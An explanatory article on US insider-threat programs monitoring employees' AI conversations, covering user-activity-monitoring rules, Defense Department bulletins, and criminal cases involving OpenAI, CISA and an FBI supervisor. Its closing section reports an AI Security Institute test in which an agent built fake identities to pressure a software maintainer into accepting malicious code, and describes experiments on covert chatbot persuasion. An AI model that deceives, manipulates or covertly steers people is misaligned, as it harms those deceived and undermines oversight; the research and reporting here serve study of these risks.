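# Monitoring employees' AI conversations for insider-threat indicators

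## How insider-threat programs came to take an interest in AI conversations

An insider threat is the risk that someone with authorized access harms an organization, on purpose or through carelessness. The person may leak documents, steal designs, spy for a foreign state, sabotage equipment or attack colleagues. To find such people early, government agencies and many large companies run insider-threat programs, whose staff gather signs of risk from security, personnel and computer records and decide what to do about them.

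AI assistants have given these offices a new kind of record. Employees enter plans, drafts, confidential documents, complaints about managers and private troubles into them, and the employer or the company behind the assistant often stores the prompts, replies and any attached files in a conversation log. In October 2025 and June 2026, security officials at the US Department of Defense advised insider-threat programs to watch for some of this content. They needed no new law, because federal rules from 2011 to 2014 already provided for recording nearly everything that a person with a security clearance does on a classified network.

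### What a program looks at

The US federal model has the fullest public documentation. The National Insider Threat Task Force's *Insider Threat Program Foundational Documents* (2011) defines an insider as anyone with authorized access to a US government resource, such as a building, file or network. Many of the duties concern a narrower group, "cleared employees", to whom the government has granted access to classified information. This group includes members of the armed forces, consultants, contractors and subcontractors as well as civil servants. The threat includes harm that an insider does "wittingly or unwittingly", so the definition covers both a spy and an analyst who pastes a secret paragraph into a public chatbot to tidy its grammar.

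Insider-threat programs draw on more than computer monitoring. Under the national standards, an agency's security and counterintelligence staff give the program access to clearance files, polygraph reports, building-access records, foreign-contact reports and financial disclosures. Information technology staff supply audit data, print logs and records of unauthorized removable media. Human resources staff supply personnel, payroll and disciplinary files. The National Insider Threat Task Force's *Insider Threat Guide* (2024) lists more personnel records as useful, including tardiness complaints, payroll garnishments, equal opportunity complaints, and substance abuse and mental health records. Established programs can also consider border-crossing data, arrest and bankruptcy records and credit reports.

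Analysts bring all this together in what the task force calls a hub. They look for indicators, which are behaviors that practitioners think are more common among people who become insider threats than among other staff. An indicator is not proof of wrongdoing, and analysts combine records partly to look for innocent explanations. For example, a personnel file might show that an employee who ran a large print job at midnight had just moved to the night shift. An AI conversation would reach the analyst alongside the same kinds of records, such as a person's pay problems, travel and disciplinary history. Those records can explain an odd remark, but they can also make a harmless one look sinister.

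### From Executive Order 13587 to the contractor rule

President Barack Obama signed Executive Order 13587 on October 7, 2011, the year after Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst, passed hundreds of thousands of government documents to WikiLeaks. The order requires every agency that operates or accesses classified computer networks to run a program to detect and prevent insider threats. It also created a task force, under the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence, to write standards binding on the whole executive branch.

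One of its provisions bars programs from seeking to deter or detect disclosures that whistleblower laws protect. An employee who asks an AI assistant how to report fraud to an inspector general may be preparing such a disclosure.

The national policy and the minimum standards followed on November 21, 2012. The 26 standards require each agency to name a senior official for the program, train its staff, give analysts access to the records described above, and have the technical capability to monitor user activity on all classified networks. Although the monitoring requirement covers only classified networks, cleared employees must sign an agreement acknowledging that the agency may monitor their activity on any of its networks and use the results against them. Banners on both classified and unclassified networks repeat the warning.

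By 2024 the task force had assessed more than 97 departments and agencies against these standards. As of 2026, the National Counterintelligence and Security Center, which publishes the task force's guides, still coordinates insider-risk work across the executive branch.

In May 2016 the Department of Defense changed its industrial security manual to require insider-threat programs at private firms with classified contracts as well. The Defense Security Service's *ISL 2016-02* (2016) gave these firms until November 30 of that year to have a written plan in place. The requirement is now in federal regulation. The eCFR's *§ 117.7 Procedures*, in the text current to July 2026, requires a contractor to "gather, integrate, and report" relevant and available information that points to a potential or actual insider threat, consistent with the 2011 order.

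The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency's *ISL 2026-01* (2026), an Industrial Security Letter of May 20, 2026, restates this for the firms that the agency (DCSA) oversees. Each firm must:

- keep a written program plan;
- appoint a cleared US citizen as the responsible senior official;
- train both the program's staff and all cleared employees;
- include the program in its annual self-inspection.

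The regulation is legally binding, but the letter is not, as DCSA notes at the top of it. Neither document mentions AI in its provisions on insider-threat programs.

### User activity monitoring and its five capabilities

The technical reach of the monitoring comes from a different document, Directive 504 (CNSSD 504), dated February 4, 2014, from the Committee on National Security Systems, which sets security rules for the government's most sensitive systems. The National Insider Threat Task Force's *NITTF Policy & Legal* page indicates that the directive is For Official Use Only, and outsiders know its content mainly through summaries.

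One of these, the National Insider Threat Task Force's *How CNSSD 504 Defines UAM*, quotes the definition of user activity monitoring (UAM). It is the technical means to watch and record what a person does, "at any time", on any device that reaches US government information. The stated purposes are finding insider threats and helping with investigations that the agency has authorized. The glossary entry NIST's *user activity monitoring*, from the US standards agency, has practically the same wording. Every executive branch agency should have five capabilities:

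- **Keystroke monitoring** records what the person types, including text that the person deletes before sending.
- **Full application content** means the material that passes through a program. The examples in the directive are email, chat, data import and data export.
- **Screen capture** takes images of what the person sees.
- **File shadowing** keeps track of a document after someone has renamed or moved it.
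- **Attribution** ties all of the collected data to a specific user.

The task force's 2024 guide has a different fifth item, the ability to set triggers or alerts based on user activity. The directive is not public, so outsiders cannot determine which list is closer to the original. A working program needs both attribution, to link an alert to a person, and triggers, so that nobody has to read everything.

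In 2014 "chat" meant messages between people, and ChatGPT didn't come out until almost nine years later. But the capability covers application content regardless of who or what is at the other end, so it includes conversations with an assistant in a browser tab or a desktop program. If an employee at a covered workstation attaches a report and asks an assistant to summarize it, keystroke monitoring picks up the request as the employee types it. Application capture can record the request, the attachment and the reply, and screen capture shows the exchange as it appeared. File shadowing can link the attachment to the original report even if the employee has given it a harmless name. A program that meets the standard therefore already has the means to collect a chatbot conversation on that device.

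User activity monitoring (UAM) software may not flag the relevant data it records until analysts write a trigger, a set of logical statements that runs against the data stream and produces an alert when something matches. A trigger might fire on an unusual volume of downloads or on a certain phrase. "Tuning" UAM means writing and adjusting these triggers, which changes what analysts are shown but not what the software can record.

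UAM installations do not meet the standard everywhere. The task force acknowledges that UAM is difficult to deploy on some network segments, especially those for the most restricted programs, where agencies rely on local auditing instead.

### Where monitoring is mandatory

The duty to monitor depends on the network and on who runs it.

| Setting | Duty to monitor user activity | Basis |
|---|---|---|
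| Federal classified networks | Yes, with the five capabilities | Minimum standards and CNSSD 504 |
| Unclassified federal systems with information on weapons systems or military operations | Yes | CNSSD 504 |
| Contractors' classified systems | Yes, but manual monitoring is enough | Contractor regulation |
| Other unclassified federal networks | Audit logs, not UAM | Federal information security standards |
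| Contractors' unclassified systems | None in the contractor regulation; a contract may add duties | Contract terms |
| Companies with no classified work | None under these rules | Employer's choice, within the law |

The contractor regulation is looser than the federal directive. Section 117.18 (eCFR) calls for monitoring of network activity, "either automated or manual", and leaves the details to guidance from the overseeing agency. Its requirements also don't cover unclassified systems that hold controlled unclassified information (sensitive government material that isn't classified).

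Some years ago, Nicole Diresta, an executive at the security vendor Forcepoint, argued in Federal News Network's *How monitoring user activity on unclassified networks can help protect classified networks* that no directive required user activity monitoring (UAM) on unclassified government networks. Forcepoint stood to benefit from wider monitoring, and her claim was too broad even then, since CNSSD 504 covers some unclassified military systems. A statute narrows the gap a little further. According to PolicyRisk's summary, *§2225 Insider Threat Detection*, it requires the Secretary of Defense to have a program to detect insiders who misuse classified or controlled unclassified information, using tools that include electronic auditing of unusual user activity. Such auditing does not necessarily involve recording the text of conversations.

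For most civilian agencies and for private employers, the gap remained in 2026. It complicates monitoring of AI use because classified networks have no connection to the public internet, so employees can't use the popular chatbots on them. They reach those chatbots from unclassified office machines, where UAM is mostly optional, or from their own phones. Some agencies have voluntarily extended UAM to unclassified networks, and the task force reports that these agencies found it useful for putting odd behavior in context.

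### Content, metadata and the kinds of assistant

The difference between UAM and ordinary audit logs matters a great deal for conversations. Audit logs mostly record metadata, such as the user, the time, the tool and the file names, while UAM also captures the content. A program could learn from metadata that an engineer uploaded a file called "turbine_specs" to an outside chatbot at 11 pm, but not whether the engineer wanted a translation or was preparing a sale. The task force's guide warns agencies against treating audit logs as an adequate substitute for UAM because logs typically lack keystrokes, screenshots and file content.

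The conversations either method can capture depend on whose assistant the employee is using. The employer provides and administers an enterprise assistant, so it may be able to obtain logs from the service itself. An employee uses a personal assistant through an account the employer does not administer, on any device, so the employer can see the conversation only if it passes through a monitored machine or network.

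A companion chatbot is one that people use mainly for friendship, romance, role play or emotional support. In ClearanceJobs' *The Security Clearance Risks of AI Companions and Chatbots* (2026), a lawyer who has represented clearance holders for 27 years distinguishes chatbots that help with work from companions for personal conversation. The distinction is useful, but it is based on the purpose of the conversation, not on who owns the account. Companions usually run on personal accounts, but an employee can also tell the office assistant about a divorce, and the employer may then hold the log.

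### The bulletins of October 2025 and June 2026

Some security writers worried about companion chatbots before the Defense Department addressed the issue. After Jack Teixeira, a member of the Air National Guard, leaked classified documents online in 2023, Scientific American published a warning that users might be telling virtual partners about their work and sharing secrets that could be used to blackmail them. A foreign intelligence service could then exploit the transcripts. At the time, no counterintelligence guidelines existed for people who used these apps.

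The department's advice came from its Insider Threat Management and Analysis Center (DITMAC), part of DCSA. In an account on DVIDS, the military's media service, DCSA's director, David Cattler, traced the center's origin to the Manning and Edward Snowden leaks and to the Washington Navy Yard shooting, in which a Navy contractor attacked coworkers. Cattler attributed the attack to personal resentments and possible mental illness, with no foreign power involved. That history gives the center reason to consider an employee's state of mind as well as missing documents, and its advice on AI covers both.

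The October 2025 bulletin lists two uses of AI as concerning behavior: seeking psychiatric advice from AI tools, and using relational chatbots (called companion chatbots above) at work. The June 2026 bulletin advises programs to tune their UAM to detect "concerning conversations with AI chatbots and companions".

The later advice requires more intrusive monitoring than some of the earlier list does. Without anyone reading a message, a network log can show that someone opened a companion site at work, but software or an analyst must examine the content of a conversation to detect that it is concerning. The June wording also covers AI chatbots generally, including the enterprise assistant that an employee may have to use for work. Whether a request for psychiatric advice indicates anything about the risk a person poses, and whether reading it is legal, are separate questions.

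Both bulletins are short advisory sheets. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency describes the series, called the BTAC Bulletin, as a monthly newsletter in *DITMAC releases new insider threat podcast, “Beyond the Bulletin”* (2025). Agencies and contractors can ignore it without breaking any rule, though contractors may hesitate to disregard a suggestion from the body that assesses their programs. Neither bulletin gives any detection results, such as how many conversations a program flagged or how many of those flags led to a real case.

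Outsiders cannot easily tell how many programs have followed the June advice, because the task force recommends classifying an agency's UAM plan and keeping the logic of its triggers from everyone outside the program, including the agency's own IT staff.

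## What an AI conversation can reveal about an employee

A search history shows an investigator which topics an employee looked up. A conversation with an AI assistant often includes the reason, because people explain their situation to get a useful answer. They attach the document they are working on, mention who it is for, and ask again when the first reply falls short. The assistant's replies may also repeat personal details that the user gave earlier.

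This makes conversation logs attractive to insider-threat programs. But most of what employees write is harmless, so analysts need some idea of what to look for. Possible indicators fall into four groups:

- exposure, when an employee puts sensitive material into a tool;
- preparation, meaning questions that would help someone carry out a harmful act;
- motive, which covers grievance, debt and divided loyalty;
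- distress, or a strong attachment to a chatbot.

A prompt in any of these groups usually has an innocent explanation, and an analyst normally needs a record from outside the conversation to judge it. The prompts in this table are invented.

| Group | Sample prompt | Common innocent explanation | Record that would help separate the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | "Put this contract summary into plain English" (restricted document attached) | The employee wants help with routine work and overlooked the marking, or has permission | The document's marking, the list of approved tools and any exception the employee holds |
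| Preparation | "Does copying files to a USB drive trigger an alert?" | The employee administers the alerts, or wants to avoid breaking a rule | Job role and assigned tasks, then file-copy logs for the following days |
| Motive | "They passed me over again and I owe $40,000. What are my options?" | The employee wants career or debt advice | Access logs showing whether the employee has begun opening files that the job does not require |
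| Distress or attachment | "Since the divorce you're the only one I can talk to" | The employee is lonely and is coping | Often none; a marked change in conduct at work may justify an offer of help |

### How much each group tells an analyst

Exposure is the easiest group to act on because nobody has to predict what the employee will do next. Once an employee has pasted a restricted document into an outside service, the document has left the organization, whatever the employee intended. Software can often detect this by recognizing a marking in the text or matching the text to a known file.

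Disclosures are harder to detect when they build up slowly. The security-clearance lawyer writing in ClearanceJobs imagines a clearance holder who uses a chatbot to organize tasks and draft summaries. This person enters more and more detail, believing it is unclassified and harmless, until the agency decides that some of it should never have gone into an outside tool. Software that checks one prompt at a time could miss the pattern. Because some agencies permit limited use of approved tools and others prohibit certain platforms, the same prompt can also be routine in one office and a violation in another.

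Preparation has the closest connection to deliberate harm, but its meaning depends heavily on who is asking. An engineer who tests the company's file-copy alerts needs the same answers as a thief who wants to avoid them. An employee who plans to report fraud may also ask which records to keep. Analysts can check the person's role straight away. If the role doesn't explain the questions, they may have to wait and see what the person does, which makes the warning less useful.

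Conversations that suggest a motive are weaker evidence, because many employees resent a manager or owe money and very few of them go on to harm their employer. Monitoring for signs of divided loyalty also risks being unfair. An employee with elderly parents abroad may ask an assistant about jobs, schools and flights there for family reasons, and a program that flags such questions will flag immigrants far more often than other staff.

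The evidence for treating distress or attachment as an indicator is the weakest, although the Defense Department's October 2025 bulletin lists both psychiatric advice from AI and companion chatbots at work. The lawyer in ClearanceJobs does not consider companion use disqualifying in itself, but he says that relying on a companion excessively, or telling it highly sensitive personal information, could raise doubts about someone's judgment, reliability or openness to manipulation. He reports that questions about AI use already come up in clearance cases in the intelligence community. However, he gives no real case of harm, and his example of a foreign power exploiting a romance with an AI comes from a film.

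An employee who is emotionally attached to an AI companion could still cause harm by telling it about classified work. A monitoring program can look for that exposure without treating loneliness as a sign of disloyalty. Security writers have also warned of blackmail, which depends on an outsider getting hold of the conversation transcript. An employer that keeps its own copy adds another place from which the transcript could leak.

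### The OpenAI bugging case

In October 2026 federal prosecutors charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer at OpenAI, with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations. He is presumed innocent, and the following account of his conduct is the prosecution's. It involves two AI tools, only one of which his employer clearly controlled.

According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), staff found an audio recorder on September 30 in an executive conference room in San Francisco. It was hidden in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port on the back of a television. OpenAI determined that someone had installed it around September 28. Meetings in the room often covered confidential research, product plans and dealings with governments. Alfozan had worked at the company since July 2025 and had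 no authority to use the room or join meetings there.

About six weeks before the installation, he allegedly began asking OpenAI's internal productivity agent, an AI tool for its staff, about meeting rooms. *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot* (Gioino, 2026) reports that he asked which rooms held six or more people and where the company met outside partners. *OpenAI Engineer Charged Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), a blog post that relays BBC reporting on the complaint, dates the questions from August 17 to September 16. The questions also covered building addresses, room calendars, the location of "leadership and exec" meetings and, in one case, that day's meetings in a particular room.

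The questions about a recorder came later and from a different account. Prosecutors link that account to Alfozan's wife, whom they have not charged, and say it shared identifiers and internet addresses with his own chatbot account. Between September 24 and 30, the person using it asked for help building "a continuous audio recorder" with live listening and an encrypted memory card. They also asked about a second unit that would start when someone spoke, a third unit, and a way to "silence boot output". On September 27 and 28, prompts from the account allegedly included two details of the recorder that staff later found, a custom header and its MAC address (a number that identifies a piece of network hardware).

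Gioino reports that office cameras had recorded Alfozan near the room on ten days in September. The room itself had no camera when the device was planted, but one installed by October 5 filmed him checking behind the television. That day he also left a bag in a printer room, where security staff found his wallet, his ID and a second recording board. A photo caption in KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026) describes the October 5 footage as showing him planting a device, which conflicts with the Justice Department's account that staff had found the first recorder five days earlier.

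The FBI arrested him on October 9, and OpenAI fired him. At first it was unclear whether the recorder had captured anything, because OpenAI couldn't recover or decrypt any files from a copy of the recorder's memory card. Prosecutors later said they had found hundreds of audio files on his personal computer. According to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), these include dozens of recordings of meetings or conversations at OpenAI throughout September. Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026) adds that investigators found AI-generated transcripts, which he had allegedly sorted by date and content. Prosecutors also say he uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential files, according to Moon's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi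 government* (2026).

The alleged signs of divided loyalty came from messages between people and from travel plans. Goudsward (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI employee accused of planting device appears to have Saudi backing*, describes a detention memo in which prosecutors quote a Saudi royal trying to recruit Alfozan for an AI role. The royal wrote, "Saudi needs you more then the US!" and Alfozan replied, "100." Focal News dates the exchange to May 2026 and reports that he used WhatsApp to communicate with the royal. He also planned to fly to Riyadh during a two-month parental leave. His wife told investigators that she and their son intended to move to Saudi Arabia permanently and that he would eventually follow.

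On October 19, Magistrate Judge Alex Tse ordered the former OpenAI engineer held without bail before trial as a flight risk, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). On November 24, Tse allowed his release on a $1 million bond. The engineer was to pay half, and three long-term friends were to guarantee the rest, according to AFP's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). His lawyers had argued that prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence of trade-secret theft or of work for the Saudi government. Tse cited insufficient evidence that the engineer was spying for that government, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*.

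Prosecutors asked the court on November 25 to revoke the release, and a hearing was due on December 3. Jury selection is due to begin on January 20, 2027. The charge is still intercepting conversations, which carries up to five years in prison, though prosecutors said in October that they might add more charges.

### What each log could have shown beforehand

Several records of the alleged plan existed before staff found the device, but different people held them.

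| Record | Alleged dates | What it could have shown at the time | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp messages with a Saudi royal | May 2026 | Interest in a job abroad | The people writing |
| Questions to the internal productivity agent | August 17 to September 16 | Repeated interest in executive and partner meetings | OpenAI, as his employer |
| Office cameras | Ten days in September | Repeated presence near a room he could not reserve | OpenAI, as his employer |
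| Prompts from the account linked to his wife | September 24 to 30 | Someone was building an encrypted recorder | The chatbot's provider, which prosecutors have not named |

The questions to the productivity agent were the only AI conversations that OpenAI clearly held as an employer. They came early enough to be useful, but it is doubtful that anyone would have noticed them. Staff ask such tools about rooms and calendars all the time, and an engineer might want to know where partner meetings take place because one of them concerns their project. Only executives and their assistants could reserve the room in question, so a trigger could have flagged staff who kept asking about rooms outside their access, though that trigger is much easier to think of after the arrest than before it. Camera footage of the same person waiting nearby would have strengthened the suspicion.

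Gioino asked OpenAI whether it had received an alert about the prompts before the discovery, but the company had not replied when her article appeared. There may have been an alert, though in the published account the investigation starts with the device.

The productivity agent could also have withheld the locations and calendars of rooms that a user could not reserve. The same questions would then have revealed little, and nobody would have had to read them.

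The recorder prompts look far more incriminating today, mainly because investigators know where the recorder ended up. The first recorder was built on a thumb-sized board with a microphone and a memory-card slot, which hobbyists buy for all sorts of gadgets. Someone making a baby monitor or recording birds could ask for continuous audio and live listening. Encryption and a silent start-up are odder requests, but privacy-minded hobbyists make them too. None of the quoted prompts mentions OpenAI or a conference room. Investigators could match the header and the MAC address to the recorder only once they had the device.

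These prompts also came late. If the recordings on the computer do date from throughout September, someone was already recording meetings before September 24. An instant alert on the first recorder prompt might have stopped the September 28 device, but it would not have prevented the earlier losses.

If the wife's account was on ChatGPT, which is not known, OpenAI held both sets of prompts, one as an employer and the other as a provider to the public. To connect them in advance, OpenAI would have had to search the private conversations of an employee's spouse in order to watch the employee. A company that doesn't run a popular chatbot would not have had that option.

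The prompts still do not prove who typed them. Shared identifiers connect the two accounts, but a couple may share a laptop and a home network. William Pernik, a lawyer for Alfozan, told the BBC that the defense would examine "who was responsible".

### The CISA uploads

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) defends civilian federal networks against hackers. In the summer of 2025, its acting director, Madhu Gottumukkala, uploaded government contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT. The documents were unclassified but marked "for official use only". TechRepublic's *Trump's Acting Cyber Chief Allegedly Leaked Data to ChatGPT* (2026) relays a Politico report based on accounts from four officials at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), CISA's parent department.

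According to the officials, security sensors detected the uploads in August and generated several automated warnings in the first week of that month alone. Senior officials then reviewed whether the uploads had harmed government security or broken policy, and Gottumukkala met with some of them to go over what he had uploaded. The department's acting general counsel and its chief information officer helped assess any harm. The review's conclusions, if any, are not public.

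DHS blocked ChatGPT for most staff at the time, over concern that outside systems might keep or reuse sensitive information. The department's own DHSChat keeps what users type inside federal networks. Gottumukkala had asked for special permission to use ChatGPT soon after he arrived in May. One official accused him of forcing the agency to grant permission and then abusing it.

CISA's spokesperson, Marci McCarthy, gave a different account. She said he had permission to use ChatGPT "with DHS controls in place" and that his use was "short-term and limited". She added that he last used it in mid-July 2025, under a temporary exception the department had granted to some employees.

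The dates are hard to reconcile. If he stopped in mid-July, the warnings in the first week of August came two or three weeks after his last upload. Slow processing could explain the gap, or one side may have the dates wrong. A log of the uploads with times and file names would probably settle it. Grassley (2026), who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to Gottumukkala on February 5, 2026, to ask for a copy of every uploaded document and the full findings of the review. He also asked whether anyone had contacted OpenAI about removing the material.

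The case is a fairly encouraging test of the exposure group. Automated monitoring detected restricted documents going into a chatbot, even though the user was the head of the agency. The sensors were meant to prevent the loss of government data, which doesn't require software to judge a person's mood or loyalty. The warnings did not prevent the uploads, but officials learned from them that there was something to assess.

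The case also shows why an analyst needs records beyond the uploads themselves. An analyst who saw only the uploads might suspect that the employee had evaded the network's block on ChatGPT, which applied to nearly everyone. The exception rules that out, but it doesn't settle whether permission to use the tool covered these particular documents. That is presumably why Grassley also asked for any guidance that Gottumukkala had received. Neither account suggests that Gottumukkala meant to harm the government, though the federal definition of an insider threat also includes unwitting harm.

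### The FBI supervisor who asked about leaving the country

Patrick Yaroch supervised agents in the FBI's Counterintelligence and Espionage Division and held a Top Secret clearance. In the summer of 2026, prosecutors charged him with transporting and receiving stolen goods, but not with espionage. They accuse him of taking about $1 million in cryptocurrency from wallets he came across while investigating a foreign adversary.

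According to an affidavit cited in TechRadar's *FBI agent accused of stealing $1 million in crypto*, Yaroch encountered the wallets in November 2024 and searched FBI records for the account information. His job gave him access to those records. He allegedly memorized the recovery phrases, which are strings of words that give control of a wallet, and later moved the money to his own wallet in 10 to 12 transfers.

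Investigators recovered a series of dated ChatGPT conversations:

- On May 28, 2026 he asked how to invest or spend a million dollars for the greatest return.
- On June 4 he asked how a person with about that sum could move abroad and gain residency or citizenship in the EU.
- On June 17 he wanted to know if Americans need a visa to change planes in Turkey.
- On June 26 he asked for help with an email to an executive about a job opening and life in Greece.

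The FBI learned of the theft from Yaroch himself, not from these questions. On July 28 he contacted a Justice Department employee he had once worked with and asked to meet. The next day he told the employee that the situation was "eating him up inside" and that he wanted to return the money, and he filed a report on himself with the FBI's Security Division. Agents searched his home on July 31. The conversations were still on his phone, and ChatGPT's replies mentioned his age, his wife, his child and his property plans, which tied them closely to him.

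If the FBI had been able to read the counterintelligence supervisor's questions as he typed them, it would have had two months' notice that he was thinking about a million dollars and a life in Europe. According to the affidavit, however, he had already taken the money when he asked what to do with it, so the notice could have helped to stop him from leaving or spending it, but not from stealing it. The questions were also fairly ordinary. A homeowner near Washington who was approaching retirement could have asked the first two word for word.

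Other records were more specific than his ChatGPT questions. Yaroch allegedly traveled to Germany and Portugal in May and to Grenada in early July without filing the travel reports that FBI rules required. If the bureau had compared border-crossing data with his travel reports, it could have found the unreported travel at about the time he first questioned ChatGPT. An audit of his searches for wallet information might have raised concerns well before that. Unlike a chatbot question about moving abroad, an unreported trip breaks a rule that applies to everyone in the job, so an analyst has a clear reason to follow it up.

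His stated motive was not in the quoted conversations either. When he confessed, he told colleagues that he had grown frustrated because the FBI could not or would not act against the accounts. An employer might hope to find this kind of grievance in a conversation log.

### Early warning and later evidence

To serve as an early warning, an AI conversation must take place where the employer can see it and early enough for someone to act before the harm is done. It must also look unusual to an analyst who does not know what the employee will go on to do. Conversations are easier to use as evidence after the act. By then investigators have a suspect, can get a warrant for a phone or an account, and read the conversations to learn what the person intended.

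In the OpenAI case, the questions to the productivity agent came early and the employer could see them, but they were probably too ordinary to stand out. The recorder prompts were more unusual, but they came from an account the employer didn't administer and may have come after the first recordings. Yaroch's questions came after the alleged theft. The CISA uploads set off alerts at once or within weeks, but they appear to have been a careless or disputed use of an approved tool.

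None of these cases shows a conversation log giving the first warning of a deliberate insider. The OpenAI investigation began with a physical object, as far as is publicly known, and the FBI's began with a confession.

Chatbot histories are becoming familiar as evidence. *ChatGPT como testigo* (Racovsky, 2026), an article for the news site Infobae, reports that The Washington Post counted at least 12 cases in two years in which such conversations entered US court files. The count includes both civil and criminal cases and is not specific to insider cases. In one of the civil suits, a teenager was suing several social media companies over harm to his mental health. The court papers included a message he wrote to ChatGPT a year after filing the suit, in which he said his father had told him he would receive a million-dollar settlement and asked what that meant.

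Experts cited in the article consider AI chat histories unusually clear evidence of what a person was thinking. This evidence can help a court decide whether someone acted on purpose, but it is less useful to an insider-threat program, because the program has no act to connect the thoughts to and people think about many things they never do.

Public cases may make early warning look less effective than it is, because court files record the people whom nobody stopped in time. If a program noticed a worrying conversation and a supervisor then moved the employee to other work or arranged help with a debt, there would probably be no charge and no press report. Programs also keep their triggers secret, so outsiders cannot count any successes or the failures, including employees who came under suspicion for a remark that meant nothing.

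The argument for keeping logs for investigators to consult after an incident is therefore stronger than the argument for having software or analysts read them continuously. An organization could store conversations under restricted access and open an employee's log only when something else, such as a hidden device or an unreported trip, gives it a reason to. The CISA case offers some support for a narrower form of continuous monitoring, which is checking uploads for restricted documents, but none of these cases offers similar support for searching conversations for grievance or distress.

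## When the AI itself is persuading the employee

In the cases above, people allegedly used AI tools for plans they already had, and the logs mostly recorded those plans late. A log would be more useful if the AI system were persuading an employee to leak or commit sabotage. A human recruiter usually works in person or over private messages that the employer doesn't see, as the Saudi royal allegedly did on WhatsApp in the OpenAI case. An AI system has to persuade the employee in the conversation itself. If the employer records that conversation, an investigator can read both sides and check whether the employee or the AI system first suggested copying a file.

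An AI system might try to persuade an employee because it is misaligned, meaning it pursues a goal its developers did not intend and needs someone with access to achieve it. Or a hostile party might control the system, either by tampering with the instructions given to an employer's assistant or by running its own chatbot. *Chatbot Honeypot*, Scientific American's 2023 warning about companion apps, also noted that little-known developers had released many imitations and that a malicious app could hide among them. The writer set up a companion without checking who had made it, and it soon asked, "So what do you do?" The writer saw no indication at the time that the most popular apps were exploiting their users.

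### Missing signs and remaining traces

The contact reports, border-crossing data and credit reports that insider-threat programs already use can expose a human recruiter. An AI system doesn't need to meet anyone, and it may not need to pay. If it convinces an engineer that leaking a design is the right thing to do, the engineer's travel and bank balance can look normal. A foreign intelligence service behind a chatbot might still send money or arrange a handover, so these records would still have some use.

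Other traces could remain in the text:

- **Growing reliance.** The employee consults the assistant more often, on more subjects, and stops mentioning advice from other people.
- **Repeated validation of a grievance.** The assistant keeps agreeing that the employer has wronged the employee, and treats new events as further proof.
- **Requests for secrecy.** The assistant advises against telling a colleague, a spouse or the security office.
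- **A move to another channel.** The assistant suggests continuing on a personal account, a phone or a different app.

All of these also occur in harmless conversations. They mean more when the assistant introduces them than when the employee does, so an investigator needs the replies as well as the prompts.

### The nearest documented case

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no publicly documented case of an AI system recruiting an insider on its own initiative. The closest known event happened during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise in July 2026. In the most serious sequence, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 model tried to get malicious code into a real open-source software project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several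 fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. The agent also sent messages and files to real people to persuade them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code.

Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, but AISI had given it open internet access and switched off filters that normally block misuse. Even so, agents took unsanctioned actions in only 10 of the runs. The maintainer had the kind of access that makes an insider useful, but the agent was trying to trick a stranger over a few days. Persuading a loyal employee to deliberately betray their employer is a different and probably harder task.

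### What the persuasion experiments found

Several large experiments have measured how well conversational AI persuades people, though none studied cleared staff. The most relevant ones measured actions as well as opinions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 UK adults. AI models tried to persuade participants to sign a real petition with their name and email address, in conversations averaging seven minutes. Compared with people who chatted about a neutral topic, these participants were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign in the first experiment and 19.7 points more likely in the second.

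The effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. If the same is true at work, an AI recruiter would be most likely to succeed with employees who already resent their employer. But signing a petition is legal and involves almost no effort or risk, while an employee who leaks classified documents risks prison. The researchers also paid participants to have the conversation.

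People often fail to notice when a chatbot is steering them. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports an experiment in which 2,012 frequent e-book readers chose a book from a catalog. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the titles as sponsored. Of the participants who used an ordinary search page, 22.4% chose a sponsored title, compared with 61.2% of those who used a chatbot that promoted those titles. When the researchers told the chatbot to hide its intent, the figure was 40.7%, and only 14.6% of those participants reported any bias.

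An employee may therefore be unable to report reliably on how an AI system persuaded them, which is a reason to keep a record that someone else can read. The result is weaker evidence of how far a chatbot could push a cleared employee, because little was at stake. In every version of the experiment, most participants accepted a dollar to give up the book they had chosen.

The longest experiment is more reassuring. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a general-purpose chatbot. After four weeks of normal use, some participants' chatbots began to argue against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Eight weeks of this moved opinions by only 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for a single openly persuasive conversation.

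The chatbot in the hidden-campaign group had few opportunities to promote the policy. It raised the policy in about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten participants never encountered it. Participants whose conversations gave it more opportunities were no more persuaded than the rest. The group was also slightly more likely to say that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it.

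An aggrieved employee might give the AI far more openings by bringing up the same dispute every day. But a cleared employee's loyalty is probably harder to shift than an opinion on a policy that most people rarely think about. Velez and colleagues also point out that covert persuasion has to appear in what the chatbot writes, so outsiders can look for it, which favors logging. In their experiment, the passages naming the policy had a median length of 54 words in stealth conversations and 212 in open ones. Longer arguments are easier to find in a log, and they seem to work better, at least on political opinions.

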